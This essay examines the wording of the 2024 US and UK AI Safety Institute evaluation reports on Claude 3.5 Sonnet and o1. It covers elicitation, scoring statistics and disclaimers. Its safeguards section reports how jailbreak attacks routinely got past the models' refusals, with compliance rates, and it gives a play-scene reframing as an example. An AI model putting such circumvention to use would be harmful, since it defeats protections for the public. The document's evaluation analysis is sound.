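# The wording of AI model evaluation reports by the US and UK government AI institutes

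## The institutes and their evaluation reports

An AI model evaluation report describes how a model performed on biology questions, computer-security puzzles, and programming tasks, and how it responded to attempts to talk it into answering requests it should refuse. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) published their first joint report in November 2024. Both have since published more reports under new names.

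The reports usually come in a short form and a long one. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on the first model they tested together, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is at least 46 pages long. The web post that summarises it takes less than ten minutes to read. Most officials and legislators probably read a few sentences of the post and none of the tables, so what they learn from the testing depends on small choices of wording, such as whether a score is called "comparable" to another or "lower", and on whether a caveat appears next to the number it qualifies.

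### Origins and early access

According to the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of the UK's AI Security Institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one AI researcher when the institute's chair joined the government in June 2023; by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) dates the institute's establishment to November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At that summit, 11 countries and the leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. The institute tested an unreleased model soon afterwards, as the Chancellor announced in the Budget in early 2024. It relied only on the Bletchley agreement, because the UK had passed no new AI legislation.

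President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the creation of US AISI, which sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. NIST calibrates instruments and writes voluntary standards, but it does not regulate AI. In April 2024 the US and British governments signed a memorandum promising to coordinate their testing. That August the institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under both, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive major new models before and after their public release, do research with the companies, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

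These arrangements gave the institutes access and a chance to comment, but no say over whether a model was released. The 2024 reports fit that role, as both came out after the models they evaluated. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December. In both cases the institutes had shared findings with the developer before release, so the company could have acted on them, but the public could not have used either report to argue about whether the model should be released.

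### What the institutes can do in December 2026

Neither body has since gained the power to stop a release. UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 with the same initials, still has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026. That autumn, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October the British government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the institute's transfer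 from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the prime minister.

The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it was still at NIST (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

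President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second channel. The Director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under section 3(c) it cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected that assessments under the order might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House completed the framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, so outsiders have had trouble checking how the scheme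 works in practice.

It is also unclear who controls what the American centre publishes. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, said that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre had suddenly stopped making its model reports public. The centre may therefore have written reports that it has not published, and outsiders cannot tell how any unpublished ones would compare with the rest.

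### The layers of a publication

An evaluation can reach the public in as many as five layers, and the wording tends to get firmer towards the top.

When NIST announced the 2024 agreements, it quoted the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly: "Safety is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation." Communications staff usually draft such quotations, and journalists like them because they can print them unchanged. Kelly's sentence states a policy position, which no test result could confirm or refute. The two evaluation posts of 2024 contain no quotation of this kind.

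The second layer is the press release or web post, which the institute publishes under its own name for officials, reporters and interested members of the public. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* is a typical early example. It opens with the evaluation's purpose and methods, then covers each subject in turn, with nearly all the numbers in a short bulleted list of key findings for each one. These bullets are the third layer and the part people are most likely to copy into a briefing or news story.

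The technical report is the fourth layer. Engineers and scientists write it for their peers, developers and other testers, and it contains the methods, error bars and appendices. The Sonnet report refers readers to the blog post for background and a summary, and the post refers them to the report for detail.

The last layer consists of disclaimers, which have no fixed place. In the Sonnet post, the institutes put the purpose of the comparisons near the top, a warning about margins of error just above the first findings, a limit on what safeguard tests can show near the end, and the word "preliminary" in the conclusion. Anyone who quotes a single bullet point leaves out all four. More careful readers did notice the limits. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, recorded that the institutes had reported results but had made no statement about safety or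 fitness for release.

### How the tests work

The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers. For harder tasks, the evaluators turn the model into an agent by giving it a goal and software tools in a virtual environment. It then works step by step until it finishes or reaches a step limit. The surrounding software and prompts are called the scaffold. If a model works out the right command but types it in a format the tool cannot read, it fails with a bare scaffold but may pass with one that returns an error message and allows another try. Elicitation is the work of finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so a low score can reflect either a lack of ability or too little time spent on elicitation.

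Many of the cyber scores come from capture-the-flag challenges. The evaluators hide a string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and find it. Grading is easy because the flag is either right or wrong, but a model that completes most of a break-in scores the same as one that makes no progress. In 2024 US AISI used 40 publicly available challenges. UK AISI used 47, including 32 that it or its partners had kept private. Private challenges reduce the risk that the model saw the solutions in its training data. Max Fenkell of the testing company Scale AI similarly told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

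A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@10 is the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts. If a model has a 10% chance on every attempt at every task, and the attempts are independent, its Pass@1 is 10%. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so its Pass@10 is about 65%. Pass@10 is more relevant to an attacker who can easily retry, and Pass@1 to a user who needs the job done the first time. Comparing one model's Pass@10 with another's Pass@1 would be an error, and readers couldn't detect it from a summary that says only "solved 65% of tasks".

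These numbers mean little alone, so the institutes print them beside the scores of reference models, which are models that were already available. For the upgraded Sonnet, they used its predecessor and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The posts often compare the tested model only with "the best reference model" on a given test, which may differ from test to test. This sets a slightly harsh standard, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to slightly overstate the true ability of the model that got it.

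How noisy the scores are is a matter of arithmetic. With 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so no smaller difference is possible on a single run through the set. Both posts of 2024 gave 35% as the score of the best reference model on US AISI's 40 challenges, which is 14 tasks out of 40. The standard error, a measure of how far the score might move if the evaluators had drawn a different sample of similar tasks, is roughly

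√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 points. (The divisor is 39 and not 40 because the spread has to be estimated from the same sample.) A conventional 95% range is about two standard errors either side, from roughly 20% to 50%. To halve the standard error the evaluators would need about four times as many tasks.

Comparisons between two models are a little less uncertain, because both models face the same tasks and a hard set lowers both scores. Only the tasks on which they differ affect the gap. If one model solves three tasks that the other misses, and the other solves two that the first misses, the first leads by one task, or 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 5.6 points. The lead could easily vanish or reverse with another 40 tasks. The standard error also doesn't account for weak elicitation or leaked solutions, so it is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. NIST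 has since argued in AI 800-3 that evaluations gain statistical validity when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results.

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's built-in defences make it refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets round these safeguards. For example, a model might refuse a plain request for instructions to make a poison but comply when the request is written as a scene in a play. High scores in a cyber test and frequent success with jailbreaks are separate findings, and the worrying case is a model with both. Safeguards matter less for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because its users can retrain it to stop refusing. Evaluators can test such a model without permission once it is public, but they can test it earlier only if the developer shares it.

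### Questions for every report

Readers of any of these reports first need to establish what the model is being compared with. The same score can be both "comparable to reference models" and "below human experts", but the two phrases leave very different impressions. Readers then need to check whether the text expresses uncertainty with an error bar, a general warning or nothing, and whether the verb fits the size of the gap, since "outperformed" is a strong word for a difference of one task in 40.

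Solving a test puzzle is evidence of a model's skill, but the model endangers hospitals or power grids only if someone wants to attack them, gets more help from the model than from a search engine, and gets past defences that the test left out. A report may argue that these conditions hold, or may say only that the model "could" cause harm. The intended reader also matters, because a developer fixing a model, an official deciding what software to buy and a legislator drafting an export rule need different things from the same result, and a sentence written for one of them can mislead another.

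The main reports, with their dates or those of the models, are:

- 19 November 2024: US AISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- 18 December 2024: the same two institutes on o1, in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.
- September 2025: CAISI on several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of November 2025 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
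- April 2026 (date of testing): CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- CAISI on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.
- 2026: UK AISI's own evaluations, and a joint report by UK AISI and CAISI on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The two 2024 reports are pre-deployment evaluations, done with the developer's cooperation before the public could use the models. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 cover foreign models that anyone could already download, and their likely readers are people deciding whether to use those models or how to compete with the companies that make them.

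## The November 2024 report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first joint exercise covered four subjects: biology, computer security, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, discussed methods and results with the other, and shared initial findings with Anthropic before the release. The headline of MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks, which is fair, since the institutes called the tests "separate but complementary". UK AISI withheld its biology findings and gave no reason, so the published biology conclusions rest on US AISI's tests alone, and readers cannot tell whether the British tests agreed. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the British institute often withholds results, citing security and intellectual property.

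According to the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI first ran early versions of the tests on practice tasks, read the logs for faults that were limiting the model's performance, and adjusted prompts and software. They then ran the full set. While reviewing the results, they found and fixed a few bugs in the real test tasks.

The institutes name three reference models but did not run every test on all three. US AISI ran its biology and cyber tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, but neither institute reports a software score for it. The British cyber section gives reference figures only for the older Sonnet and GPT-4o. The post's recurring phrase "the best reference model evaluated" therefore often means the better of two models.

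### The disclaimer

In the first sentence of a disclaimer on the technical report's first page, US AISI and UK AISI tell readers not to take the results as a sign of whether any system is "safe or appropriate for release". Neither Anthropic nor a critic could therefore cite the report as clearance for release or as a finding of danger.

The first half of that restriction has a clear scientific basis. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science as "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a system as safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that evaluations could not confidently rule out all risks, and that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could be done only inside the companies. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but a clean result may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. By this reasoning,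 a bad enough result could show that a system is unsafe, though no result could show that it is safe. The disclaimer excludes both verdicts, which is more than the science requires, perhaps because the institutes have no say over releases.

The report next describes the work as a "partial assessment" because the tests covered a narrow set of subjects at one point in time, with methods that were still changing, on a pre-release version of the model. Judging how large or likely a harm is would also take information that the institutes did not collect. The limitation to one point in time has become the most significant, and the Sonnet scores are now useful mainly as a historical record. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cites the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

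In the disclaimer, the institutes also write that the comparison with reference models "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" and serves only "to aid scientific interpretation and research". This is hard to reconcile with the summary in their post, where US AISI and UK AISI told readers that the comparisons were there "to assess the relative capability improvements" of the upgraded model. All five numerical results in the post set the model's score beside that of a rival or predecessor, so a reader would take the comparison to be the main result.

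Part of the explanation is probably that NIST tests commercial goods and has long used wording of this kind to keep vendors from advertising its results, for example by claiming that the government ranked their product first. In the same paragraph, the report states that the comparison does not endorse any system or its suitability for a task, and in the next, that naming a product does not imply a recommendation. This wording also keeps officials from using the ranking for anything else.

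### Agents tuned to Sonnet

The warning also has a technical reason. US AISI and UK AISI adjusted their agents mainly to get good performance from the two Sonnet models, so the OpenAI models were tested with tools that suited a competitor. UK AISI may already have had much of this tooling. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted Anthropic's statement that UK AISI had tested the older Sonnet before its release in June 2024.

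The institutes call the result "a conservative estimate", which usually means one that avoids overstating an effect. Here the testers were looking for a possible jump in dangerous ability and most wanted to avoid missing one. The tuning favoured Sonnet so that a jump would show up if it existed. If Sonnet still only matches o1-preview, a real lead on those tasks is unlikely, but if it scores higher, the lead may come from the tuning. The estimate is therefore conservative for someone worried about a new threat, but it may overstate Sonnet's lead for someone who wants to know which company has the better model. The institutes acknowledge this problem when they warn of "arbitrary performance differences", particularly small ones.

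Comparisons between the two Sonnets avoid most of this problem because both models benefited from the tuning. It therefore matters which model was the "best reference model" in each test, but the post never names that model or mentions the tuning.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how two weeks of concentrated tuning of one leading model's agent raised its score on a set of cyber practice tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Most of the gaps in the Sonnet post are smaller than that.

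The testers gave each model the same number of attempts and messages, but a message from one model may cost far more than a message from another, which also complicates the comparison. Anthropic left OpenAI's o1 family out of its own comparison tables for a related reason, explaining in its *Model Card Addendum* that those models do extensive computation before they respond.

Although the method tends to overstate Sonnet's lead over OpenAI's models, its absolute scores tend to understate what Sonnet can do. US AISI and UK AISI had little time, spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and expected users to find techniques that would improve the model's performance. The Effective Altruism Forum post had made the same criticism of the June test, that an evaluator with shallow access might miss abilities that users would find with more time.

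### Cyber scores and the British skill scale

The post's first cyber finding is that the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of US AISI's 40 public challenges (13 challenges), compared with 35% (14 challenges) for the best reference model. Both figures are Pass@10 rates, but US AISI and UK AISI did not mention this in the post.

The task-by-task table in US AISI and UK AISI's technical report shows that the older Sonnet and o1-preview each finished ahead of the upgraded Sonnet because of a single successful attempt. Both solved 14 challenges. All four models solved 12 of these, and the upgraded Sonnet also solved a thirteenth. The remaining challenge for each was one that it solved in one of ten attempts and that no other model solved.

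On Pass@1, the upgraded Sonnet came out slightly ahead, with 26.5% against 25.8% for o1-preview, 25.3% for the older Sonnet and 19.0% for GPT-4o. The standard errors were between five and seven points. The institutes handle this well in the technical text, where they write that on both measures any difference between Sonnet and the best reference model was smaller than measurement error. The post, however, reports only the measure on which Sonnet came out slightly behind.

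The same table contains a firmer result that the institutes left out of the post. US AISI recorded how long the first human team took to solve each of the 40 challenges in competition. Sixteen took more than 75 minutes, and none of the four models solved any of these in ten attempts. The competitions had different rules, so 75 minutes is only a rough marker. An official would still have learned more about the limits of these models from this result than from a difference of one task.

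UK AISI graded its challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. Its scale has seven levels:

- Level 0: no cybersecurity skill.
- Level 1, "technical non-expert": a novice in security with some technical background, such as a software engineer.
- Level 2, "cybersecurity apprentice": one to three years of professional experience.
- Level 3, "cybersecurity practitioner": three to ten years.
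- Level 4, "cybersecurity expert": a veteran with deep knowledge.
- Levels 5 and 6: the skills of a moderately resourced and a well-resourced nation state.

Most tasks were at levels 1 and 2, and the hardest were at level 4. The task creators proposed each task's level, and a researcher at the institute adjusted the ratings to make them consistent. Many tasks have several ratings, because breaking into a system may require a novice's knowledge of networks but an apprentice's skill at finding flaws.

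US AISI and UK AISI caution that there is "no guarantee that these tasks reflect realistic workflows for the indicated actors". An apprentice's work includes reading logs, talking to colleagues and keeping systems running, while a challenge has one hidden string to find and a definite end. "Solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks" is therefore easy to misread as meaning that the model could do about a third of a junior security worker's job. The post includes the label but not the caution.

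UK AISI has also changed its definition of apprentice level. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, described it as less than one year of experience, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, returned to roughly one to three years. The December 2025 report also put the best models' success on apprentice tasks at 50% on average. Comparing that with Sonnet's 36% understates the progress, because the 36% is a Pass@10 rate and the 50% is an average over attempts.

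There were only 14 apprentice tasks. The upgraded Sonnet solved five (36%), and the best reference model, the older Sonnet, solved four (29%). By the method of the previous section, the standard error of the 36% alone is about 13 points. US AISI and UK AISI also give scores on 29 non-expert tasks, 90% for the upgraded model and 82% for its predecessor, a difference of about two tasks. They left these scores out of the post, perhaps because apprentice tasks sound more relevant to serious attacks.

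The largest gap between the two models in the British cyber results is on a subset of 17 non-expert tasks that involve exploiting known types of weakness. The upgraded Sonnet solved 82% of these and the older one 59%, a difference of four tasks. The improvement may be real, but when testers divide a small set of tasks in many ways, the largest gap they find is often partly luck.

The British testers also tried helping the model with three tasks that it had failed. They gave hints, corrected its course and in one case supplied the strategy and the outline of the code. Sonnet understood parts of each problem but completed none of them. This suggests that a lack of hints was not the only reason for the failures, and it bears directly on whether the model could be a useful partner for a person with some skill. Three tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. In the post, the institutes list this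 kind of probing among their methods but give no results from it.

### Software and AI development

US AISI's largest claim for the new model in the post comes from a set of tasks in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning model. US AISI used nine of the 13 tasks and gave each model five attempts per task. US AISI and UK AISI reported an average score of 57% for the upgraded Sonnet and 48% for the best reference model, on a scale where 0% is the starting point and 100% is the best human result.

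The technical text adds that there is "no statistically significant improvement over" the older Sonnet, which was the best reference model here. The table beneath it gives 0.573 ± 0.073 for the new model and 0.462 ± 0.053 for the old one, where the second number in each pair is the standard error. The difference is

0.573 − 0.462 = 0.111,

and if the two errors are independent, the error of the difference is

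√(0.073² + 0.053²) ≈ 0.090.

The gap is therefore about 1.2 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about two. The 95% range for the true difference runs from roughly −7 to +29 points. Because both models attempted the same nine tasks, calculating the standard error from the nine differences in score is slightly better. This gives about 0.084 and leads to the same conclusion. The upgraded model did better than the old one on six tasks and worse on three. On one of those three, which involved speeding up a language model, it scored 10% and the old model scored 47%.

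The table's 0.462 also doesn't match the post. It rounds to 46%, but US AISI and UK AISI give 48% in both the post and the technical report's list of findings, without explaining the difference. The correct figure would make the upgraded model's lead slightly larger, so there is little reason to suspect them of exaggerating. The most likely cause is a last-minute correction that reached only some pages.

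The British sections show other signs of haste. One section states that 13 tasks from one group overlap with "the 12" tasks of another, which is impossible. A family of tasks about faulty tools counts as general reasoning in the methods and as software engineering in the results. UK AISI acknowledges that it did not attempt some tasks the intended number of times, and that its labels did not always distinguish a model's failure from a technical fault.

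On the British software tasks, the upgraded Sonnet scored 66% and the older one 64%. Each score is an average over six families of tasks, and each model did better on three. On general reasoning, the upgraded Sonnet scored 47% and GPT-4o 35%. That 12-point lead shrinks to about five without one family, in which models had to work out the profitability of various activities and the upgraded Sonnet scored 87% against GPT-4o's 37%. The general reasoning comparison is also the only British one in the post where the best reference model came from OpenAI, so Sonnet had the advantage of the tuning.

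In the post, the institutes describe UK AISI's software tests as "privately developed". According to their technical report, however, UK AISI adapted just over half of the task families from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and some tasks were publicly available. UK AISI's testers note that training on the answers to public tasks could have biased the results.

The table below lists all five of the post's numerical comparisons. The errors are calculated from the institutes' task scores, with each British family of software or reasoning tasks counted as one task.

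| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | Gap in points | Approximate standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 14 apprentice cyber tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 7 | at least 7 |
| 9 machine-learning tasks (US) | 57% | 46% (48% in the post) | 11 | 8 to 9 |
| 6 families of software tasks (UK) | 66% | 64% | 2 | 9 |
| 6 families of reasoning tasks (UK) | 47% | 35% | 12 | 8 |

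None of the gaps reaches two standard errors. US AISI and UK AISI did warn in the post that "smaller differences in model performance" might fall within the margins of error. That wording suggests that the larger differences fall outside them, and readers would naturally count 57% against 48%, or 47% against 35%, among the larger ones. TIME reported that the model was better at certain software engineering tasks than any other the institutes had tested. The institutes could have said just as briefly, and more plainly, that none of the differences was statistically significant.

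### Biology

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, to compare the models with PhD-level experts. It chose five of the eight categories: DNA and protein sequences (600 questions), tables (244), figures (181), laboratory protocols (108) and molecular cloning (33). Only the experts had been allowed to skip questions, so the testers gave them the score of a random guess for each question they skipped.

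Without tools, the upgraded Sonnet scored significantly below the experts in every category except tables. The post by US AISI and UK AISI accurately describes this performance as "significantly below measured human expert baselines in most instances". US AISI then gave the models a programming environment with standard biology software for the sequence and cloning questions, because the human experts had been able to use tools for those. Cloning scores did not clearly change. On sequences, Sonnet's score rose slightly above those of the experts and the other models.

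The post summarized this as "at times exceeding measured human expert baselines". Sonnet exceeded the baseline in one category of five, but that category holds more than half of the questions and has the most precise score. The standard error of a score on 600 questions is at most about two percentage points, while on the 33 cloning questions it can be nearly nine. The institutes' wording makes the best-supported result in the section sound like an occasional exception. They also left out that Sonnet beat the reference models in that category.

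The order of the findings also affects the reader's impression. The post first gives the weaker scores from the test without tools, and describes the test with tools as a pilot. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI make the test with tools their main measurement. They argue that, where tools help, it reflects real benefits and risks more accurately because users often have such tools.

US AISI tested ordinary research skills and did not test knowledge of weapons, so the results do not directly measure the risk from biological weapons. The testers say that when a model reaches expert level on multiple-choice questions, the next step should be a study in which people attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help. By that standard, the sequence result was a reason for more testing. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, treated it as cause for alarm in *Bio Risks and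 Broken Guardrails*, while someone who read only the post's first bullet might have found it reassuring.

### Safeguards

The safeguard findings are the firmest in the report. In the post, the institutes wrote that US AISI's jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards "in most cases" and that UK AISI found the safeguards could be "routinely circumvented".

The rates support both phrases. UK AISI measured compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answered relevantly and helpfully. Under an attack the institute had developed against the older Sonnet, the upgraded model complied with 78% of requests from a public set and 72% from a private one on a single attempt. Within five attempts, the figures rose to 98% and 85%. In tests of agents carrying out harmful tasks, a different attack raised compliance from 13% to 84%. The testers had not tuned these attacks to the new model, so a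 determined attacker could probably have done better.

US AISI used a language model to grade the answers from 1, for no help, to 5. Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1. With each of the four reported attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5. The model's grades matched those of the institute's staff exactly on 32 of 50 sample answers and within one point on 47. These figures somewhat overstate the grader's agreement with staff, because staff had adjusted it until it fitted those same 50 answers.

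The word "routinely" is accurate for the best attacks but would be too strong as a description of every attack UK AISI tried. One of the others got compliance on only 19% of requests within 20 attempts, down from 53% on the older Sonnet, although the upgraded model was more vulnerable than the older one to another attack.

A model's compliance with a harmful request also does not show that its answer is dangerous, because the answer may be wrong. Most of the British tests did not check accuracy. As a partial substitute, the testers applied their main attack to harmless science questions and found that Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed, at 60.1% with the attack and 60.6% without. This does not prove that its answers to harmful requests were correct.

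The institutes softened the findings in two ways. They described both results as "consistent with prior research" on other AI systems, and they stated that the results could not on their own determine the model's risks. The statement about risks is sound, since a company can also monitor its users and ban those who misuse a model, and neither institute tested those defences. The comparison with prior research is also true, but the exercise contributed little to it because the institutes tested only the two Sonnets' safeguards. The comparison mostly shows that Anthropic was no worse than its competitors, which matters much more for Anthropic's reputation than for judging whether the safeguards work.

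By December 2025, UK AISI had found attacks that worked across many kinds of harmful request on every system it had tested, so the claim of a common weakness held up. But the effort required varied widely between systems, which the comparison did not show. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a working attack on requests about biological misuse for one system, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The Sonnet report has no measure of effort, though US AISI said future tests should take it into account.

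In one place the summary post is firmer than the technical report. According to the post, the upgraded model "provided answers that should have been prevented", but in the technical report US AISI and UK AISI write that the tests "cannot and are not intended to determine which requests models should refuse". The tests measured only how well the defences held against requests that appeared malicious and that the models would normally refuse. The post also omits two of UK AISI's blunter statements from the technical report: that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests, and that several of the successful attacks were "basic".

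### Two readings of the caveats

One could read these qualifications as scientific care. They are mostly specific and correct. The arithmetic confirms the warnings about small differences, and the account of the tuning shows in which direction the comparisons are biased. The testers also reached a firm conclusion in the safeguard section, where they had strong evidence. Most of the capability tests were automated, and UK AISI had already argued in *Early lessons* against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

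An official could fairly reply that the report doesn't indicate what result would have been worrying. UK AISI had aimed to link its tests to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that should trigger some action, and to decide in advance which scores would count as crossing them. It also said that it drafted its reports, including the headline statements it expected to make, before a model arrived. The Sonnet report contains no thresholds, so an official who learns that the model solved five of 14 apprentice tasks can't tell whether that is a lot.

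The second reading is a stronger criticism of the post than of the technical report. A summary could have followed the whole disclaimer and still given officials the findings that the upgraded model showed no clear gain over existing models in cyber or software tests, that it failed every public cyber challenge that took the first human team more than 75 minutes, that with ordinary software it slightly outscored experts on sequence questions, and that known attacks defeated its safeguards most of the time. These findings are all in the technical report or follow from its tables, and none is a verdict on the release. The post was vague because of the findings chosen for it and because it gave a general warning about error margins without specifying which numbers the warning covered.

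Anthropic was better served because it had the findings before the release. It continued to work with both institutes, and its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that their testers have since found a range of vulnerabilities in its newer defences, which helped the company strengthen them.

Anthropic's safety policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at each level. In the *Model Card Addendum*, Anthropic concluded that the upgraded Sonnet did not require the safeguards of the third level, a judgement that the institutes had declined to make. A page earlier, the addendum mentioned the joint testing by US AISI and UK AISI but gave none of the results. A reader could easily have supposed that the two governments agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and the disclaimer that would have corrected this did not appear until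 four weeks later.

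## The December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1

US AISI and UK AISI published their second joint report on 18 December 2024, four weeks after the first. It covered o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. The institutes reused most of the November tests and kept the disclaimer nearly word for word.

US AISI and UK AISI left out the safeguard tests, which had produced the firmest findings in their November post, so the December post covers three subjects instead of four. The institutes gave no reason. A likely reason is that the version they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, as they mention in the technical report, so breaking its defences would have told them little about the product. The web post omits this detail and doesn't cover how readily o1 refuses harmful requests.

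According to the institutes' post, outside specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped US AISI with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The technical report explains only what the cyber specialists did. They read transcripts of the models at work and gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for real operations. Naming the four agencies gives the post some authority, but neither document includes the specialists' opinions, which an official would probably have found more useful than the scores.

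The most visible change from the November post is the addition of an overall finding. In December, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that o1 "largely demonstrated performance on par with the reference models tested", except for "additional capabilities" in cryptography challenges. This sentence comes before all the numbers, so a hurried reader could easily stop there.

### The version that the institutes tested

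The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. After running the full set of tests, they found that some faults remained, so they returned to the practice tasks to reduce them and then ran all the tests again. They warn that a version better suited to tools "might exhibit better performance on many evaluations", and that they make "no claims" about other versions of o1. Both warnings appear before the results in the post and the technical report.

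Tests by METR, the non-profit whose tasks UK AISI had adapted, suggest how much such faults can matter. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that an early version of o1 seemed to do worse than a public model when METR tested it with a simple scaffold. With a slightly adapted scaffold, which let it choose among six options at each step, it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done with the simple one. METR still judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious. The institutes published no such estimate for their own tests, but they did add a statement, missing in November, that their error bars do not cover the effect of a different agent design.

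It is harder to tell how the tested version relates to the one that people could use. The technical report calls it both an "early version" and "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", and the post opens with the release date. On 17 December, the day before the institutes published, OpenAI (2024) announced in *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* that it was giving developers "a new post-trained version" of the model it had released in ChatGPT two weeks earlier, and that ChatGPT would get the new version soon. Its features included function calling, the ability to use outside tools, which the tested version had struggled with.

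In mid-December, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had run many of its own safety tests on a weaker version of o1 than the one it released. He quoted an OpenAI employee who said that the released version was better, and he hoped that the two institutes had been able to test it. A few days later, their caveat showed that they had tested an earlier version.

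Readers can infer more about the finished o1 from the early version's successes than from its failures. If an early version with faulty tool use can solve a security challenge, the finished model probably can too, unless its extra safeguards make it refuse, and it may also solve challenges that the early version failed. The scores are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate, and UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the ceiling of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had. The headline finding of "on par" implies that o1 is not much more capable than existing models, which is the kind of conclusion that tests of a faulty early version support least.

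o1 did better than o1-preview in US AISI's tests but worse in OpenAI's own. On OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, a near-final o1 solved 13% within 12 attempts and o1-preview solved 16%. On the university-level challenges, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions. The tasks, agents and model versions all differed, so neither ranking settles which product was better at hacking.

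### One cyber result in two wordings

US AISI gave o1 the same 40 public challenges as in November, with ten attempts at each. o1 solved 18 of them (45%). The upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14 (35%), the older Sonnet solved 13, and GPT-4o solved 11.

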